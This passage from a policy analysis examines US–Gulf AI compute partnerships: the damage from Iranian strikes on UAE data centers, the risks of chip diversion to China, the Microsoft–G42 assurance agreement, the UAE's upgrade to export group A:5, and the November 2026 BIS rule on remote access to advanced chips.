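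Amazon divides each cloud region into several zones so that one can take over if another has a fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AWS told affected customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East. Two months later, it still could not reliably support customers in the UAE. It had suspended billing there and expected repairs to take several more months, according to heise online's *After drone attack*.

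Soliman was right that customers could move work, at least if they had prepared for it, but they had to move it out of the Gulf. AWS and Microsoft were looking at India and Singapore as alternatives, according to AGSI. Spreading data centers around the region gives limited protection against an enemy that can hit several of them on the same night. Some customers can't leave because they must keep their data in Saudi Arabia, and Amazon's new Saudi region is partly for them. The strikes were also a fairly easy test of whether work can be moved, because they mainly disrupted ordinary cloud services, which are easier to move than a model being trained on one huge cluster.

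Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* blames the attacks on the Gulf states' choice of American technology and on the US military's use of the data centers. If that is right, compute-for-alignment is a poor bargain for the Gulf, which takes on one of America's enemies as its own without a promise of American protection. But Iran also struck energy sites, ports and major cities, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, so the Gulf states would have been in danger even without American data centers.

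### What Soliman said afterwards

Soliman argued in his May 2026 article that the Gulf still had its capital, cheap energy and useful location, but his position on defence had moved a long way from the primer. He now wanted arrangements, either with the United States or among the Gulf states, that would protect compute with "the same priority as energy facilities". He left open who would provide the protection, so he was not demanding an American guarantee. But such arrangements would bring back much of the burden he had said compute would avoid, especially since the Gulf states rely heavily on American-made air defences. *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026) had argued in April that Gulf data centers could no longer be considered insulated commercial assets, because AI infrastructure had itself become a target.

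Soliman thinks such a defence is feasible. He cites figures showing that Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones up to 6 May, and that about 95 percent failed to hit anything, but 403 got through. Data centers are also fragile. Kahn reported Winter-Levy's point that an attacker can shut one down by destroying some of its cooling units. Marks writes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis had warned before the war that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers.

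Soliman said at a Middle East Institute event on 4 June that American companies "aren't going to walk away" and that businesses in the Gulf had already priced in the risk (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Less than two weeks earlier, he had written that some large cloud companies were waiting to see what happened. His prediction has held up fairly well in Saudi Arabia, where Humain announced its working AMD systems, the Nvidia expansion and the Nebius deal after the strikes. It is much harder to know whether companies have priced the risk correctly.

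In July, Soliman (2026) offered Ukraine as a model in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, rejecting the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. Ukraine has kept its digital services running through years of bombardment. But one of its best-known measures was to copy government data to servers abroad, and it has depended on air defences from the United States and Europe. Its experience is much stronger evidence that data can survive a war than that Gulf compute can do without outside protection.

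The war also made the older oil-for-security bargain more important. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil prices rose. Al Majalla reported that when US Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain in June, the talks covered Gulf security, freedom of navigation and Iran's missiles. These events fit the long overlap that Soliman expects in the primer much better than his remark to CNN that the relationship was "no longer about crude".

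## Chip licences, safeguards and the risk of diversion

The fear that China would benefit from American chips in the Gulf covered several problems, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

### The risks critics raised

Smuggling is diversion in the strict sense. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Smuggling chips out of a very large data center is probably hard, since the seller knows how many it delivered and an inspector can count them. Small shipments through trading companies are harder to track.

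Counting chips doesn't detect remote access, because the chips stay where they should be. Remote access was also largely legal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A foreign data center could therefore sell computing time to a company that was not allowed to buy the chips, although BIS could restrict this through the conditions of an individual licence.

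Another risk is that an engineer with ties to a Chinese company, or Chinese network hardware on site, could expose American technology or the contents of a valuable AI model. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* treats intellectual property theft as separate from diversion and warns about the misuse of advanced models. A Gulf government could, for example, use them for surveillance or repression without Chinese involvement.

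The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act on 15 May, the day Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location checks for advanced chips, and would make chipmakers report any diversion, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. Those measures are aimed at smuggling, and location checks would not show who is using a chip.

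Senate Democrats objected instead that the deals would deprive American developers of scarce chips and slow the building of data centers at home, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. CEPA itself was concerned about enforcement. It described the agency responsible as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped, and questioned whether the UAE would follow Washington's rules.

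In return for access, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to adopt strong protections against diversion. The Commerce Department said the campus would meet "robust US security standards". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said American cloud companies would own and operate the vast majority of the compute. That would help guard against theft and misuse, since the operators would be subject to American law. But neither government said what the protections were, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether there would be any limits on who could use the chips.

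### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

Soliman's early writing on chip controls was about the danger of refusing to sell. In *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* (2023), he warned that Gulf states could seek "partial technological decoupling from the US" if they believed American officials meant to deny them advanced chips for the long term. He thought careful diplomacy could prevent this, because the United States was still the region's main protector and the two sides were used to disagreeing.

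Over the following months, G42, the most important Gulf company, moved closer to the United States. It had worked with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, had invested in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and ran a $10 billion technology fund with an office in Shanghai. After pressure from Washington, G42 began to phase out Chinese technology, and the fund said it had sold all its investments in China. Soliman (2024), in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*, quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying the company could not deepen its American relationships and also do much more with its Chinese partners.

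The G42 case suggests that withholding chips can win concessions while China has no comparable product to sell. Lawfare draws the same lesson and argues that Washington should use the new deals to ask for more. Soliman's warning could still hold, because it was about permanent denial and Washington was offering G42 a way to get access.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The investment came with what the companies called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It has several parts:

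- The companies pledge to strengthen security and compliance across the infrastructure they share.
- They commit to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business conduct.
- G42 replaces Chinese hardware, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joins its board, where he can see more of its operations and plans.

Soliman told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the deal was a blueprint for working with other partners. Shortly before Trump's visit, *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington* (Soliman, 2025) called the agreement a "scalable model" that could extend to Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

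The agreement is strongest on preventing leakage. According to CEPA, the Biden administration's conditions included G42 cutting its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. It is less clear how violations would be detected, because Soliman doesn't explain who checks compliance or what happens after a breach. The agreement may also be hard to copy, because Microsoft runs cloud services and can see a good deal of what happens on them, while Humain buys much of its hardware from chipmakers, which know far less about how customers use it.

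G42's break with China was also less complete than it looked. Lawfare reports that control of the Chinese investments it gave up passed to a new vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who also controls G42. Tahnoon could therefore keep a financial interest in Chinese technology while G42 met the American conditions, though this arrangement doesn't give China any American chips.

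### Hedging between Washington and Beijing

Soliman told Reuters in May 2025 that the new agreement "doesn't mean abandoning China". He said the UAE would keep its trade with China but adopt American standards where they mattered most, in compute, cloud and chip supply chains. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior technology adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that Gulf governments would keep "hedging their bets" rather than choose between Washington and Beijing.

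Soliman and Goodrich agree about much of this. Soliman wrote in 2024 that it was premature to speak of an "AI alliance", since the UAE would pursue its own interests. But he thinks a country can hedge in most areas and still be reliable in a few, whereas Goodrich doubts that Washington would keep much control over equipment thousands of miles away, whatever the host country had promised.

Cloud services are a good test, because Soliman named them as an area where the UAE was adopting American standards. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's online government platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare. Aramco's venture-capital arm joined a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. The Emirati ambassador's later assurance that his country was "not hedging" would be more convincing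 if TAMM moved to an American provider.

Still, hedging matters less for chip security than Washington's ability to check where the chips are and who uses them. A government can guard Nvidia's chips well while buying Chinese cloud services for its tax forms, and avoiding Chinese contracts doesn't guarantee that it will be careful.

### The first licences

BIS approved the first chip exports under the partnership in October 2025, nearly five months after the visit. In his December report, Soliman linked the approvals to confirmation of the UAE's matching investment in the United States. According to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, the licences reportedly allowed Nvidia to supply American customers in the UAE, while Gulf governments were still trying to secure chips for their own companies.

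G42 and Humain received their approval on 19 November. Soliman writes in his January memo for the Middle East Institute that it lets "both companies" buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If that means 35,000 each, each company's chips would need about 70 megawatts at his ratio of chips to power. If the companies split the total equally, each would need about 35 megawatts. Even with 35,000 chips, G42 would use only about a third of the 200 megawatts due to open first in Abu Dhabi.

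The Commerce Department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". By May 2026, the first batch of Nvidia chips had reached the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

The embassy also describes the most ambitious safeguard in any of the agreements, a G42 system that uses cryptography to track every job on its AI clusters and continuously checks that only authorised customers are using them. American officials would be able to see the results in real time. If the system works as described, it would do much more to control remote access than counting chips would. But G42 was still piloting it, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called it voluntary. The description also comes from a government with a strong interest in reassuring Washington. On the same page, the embassy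 quotes Soliman among experts who support the partnership.

### Soliman's requests to the Commerce Department

In his January memo, Soliman asks the Commerce Department to publish its security and reporting requirements and to define the period between approval and delivery, because advanced chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. He also wants a "plug-and-play" framework that the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could use.

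Publishing the requirements is the best of these ideas. Soliman presents it mainly as a way to give investors certainty, but it would also let Congress and outside experts judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A delivery timetable makes commercial sense too, although it could push an overstretched agency to approve shipments before it has finished its checks.

The repeatable framework is harder to defend because countries present different risks. The same written standard could work in a country with a capable customs service and a few large data centers but fail in one where hundreds of small traders import electronics.

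Soliman gives very little detail on preventing diversion. He writes that the published standards should cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leakage to restricted countries, but he doesn't propose what they should require. He suggests no inspections, no way to verify where chips are or who is using them, and no penalties. The House committee was more specific about the chips' location, and G42 about their use.

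Soliman's December report lists conditions on end-users, staff on site, the location of assets and the choice of technology partners, but it attaches them to the screening of Gulf investment in the United States. He wants a faster track for that investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. The conditions would not control chips that American companies send to the Gulf. For chip exports, he asks for lighter treatment, writing that Gulf projects should not face "stringent approval processes".

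### The UAE's move to group A:5

In the same report, Soliman called on Washington to designate all six Gulf monarchies as "trusted AI allies". BIS gave the UAE a similar status on 10 July 2026, when it moved the country into Country Group A:5. Buyers in A:5 countries can receive many sensitive goods without an individual licence. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to get this status.

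BIS normally does not enforce its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips in A:5 countries, but it kept the requirement for the UAE after the move, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). An exporter can ship these chips without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user belong to the Emirati government or appear on an approved list.

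| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
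| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | They can apply to join the list |

For G42, this is a big improvement on the capped approval of November 2025, but it may not last. To keep their approved status after 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that BIS does not define what becoming a U.S. company would involve. It could mean anything from a new place of registration to American ownership, which Sheikh Tahnoon might find much harder to accept.

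The rule partly meets Soliman's requests. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days whether to add a company to the list, though this deadline covers only approval, not delivery. BIS did not publish the detailed security requirements he had asked for, saying only that it would consider American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states.

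BIS was also more cautious than Soliman, who wanted a status that would cover six states. It chose named companies and put an expiry date on the two Emirati ones. BIS's approach seems better, because a licensing officer can examine how G42 runs its data centers but cannot examine every future buyer in the Gulf.

The list is weakest on misuse by the host state. It lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced AI chips without a licence, although BIS's separate rules on prohibited uses and users still apply. This makes sense if China is the only danger, but it does little to reassure critics who worry about what the Emirati government itself might do with the chips.

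The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explains the upgrade largely in military terms. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, along with the country's commitment to prevent diversion. This fits poorly with Soliman's idea of compute-for-alignment, since the UAE seems to have gained easier access to technology partly because it was already a useful military partner.

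Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status. It remains in Country Group D:4, for which BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, so Humain still needs permission to buy them. The November 2026 rule on chip exports restored the formal licence requirement for that group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Remote access after November 2026

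The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), finally dealt with remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing large amounts of compute to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies worldwide, including on the Abu Dhabi campus. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

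The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data center later starts selling large amounts of compute to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centers that already have such customers must get one within 90 days of the rule taking effect on 19 November. BIS made an exception for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

BIS set the threshold fairly low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 would reach the threshold. A Chinese company could still rent a smaller cluster without triggering the requirement, but the rule combines the capacity of data centers that operate as a linked system, which makes it harder to split a large order among several buildings.

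Enforcement will depend on how well operators know their customers. A Chinese company could rent computing power through a foreign firm whose ownership is hard to trace, so BIS requires data centers to check for indirect ownership. BIS also threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE now has a lot to lose from a downgrade, which may give it a stronger incentive to prevent evasion than the promises it made in 2025.

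The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempted American companies that meet reporting conditions. This is very different from Soliman's idea of one framework that new countries can simply join.

Soliman doesn't mention remote access in his January memo, even though the data centers he wants built would mainly sell compute over the internet. He expects them to serve customers across Asia and Africa, where Chinese companies also do a lot of business. The operators will have to find out who is behind each large order, and Soliman doesn't advise them on how to do it.
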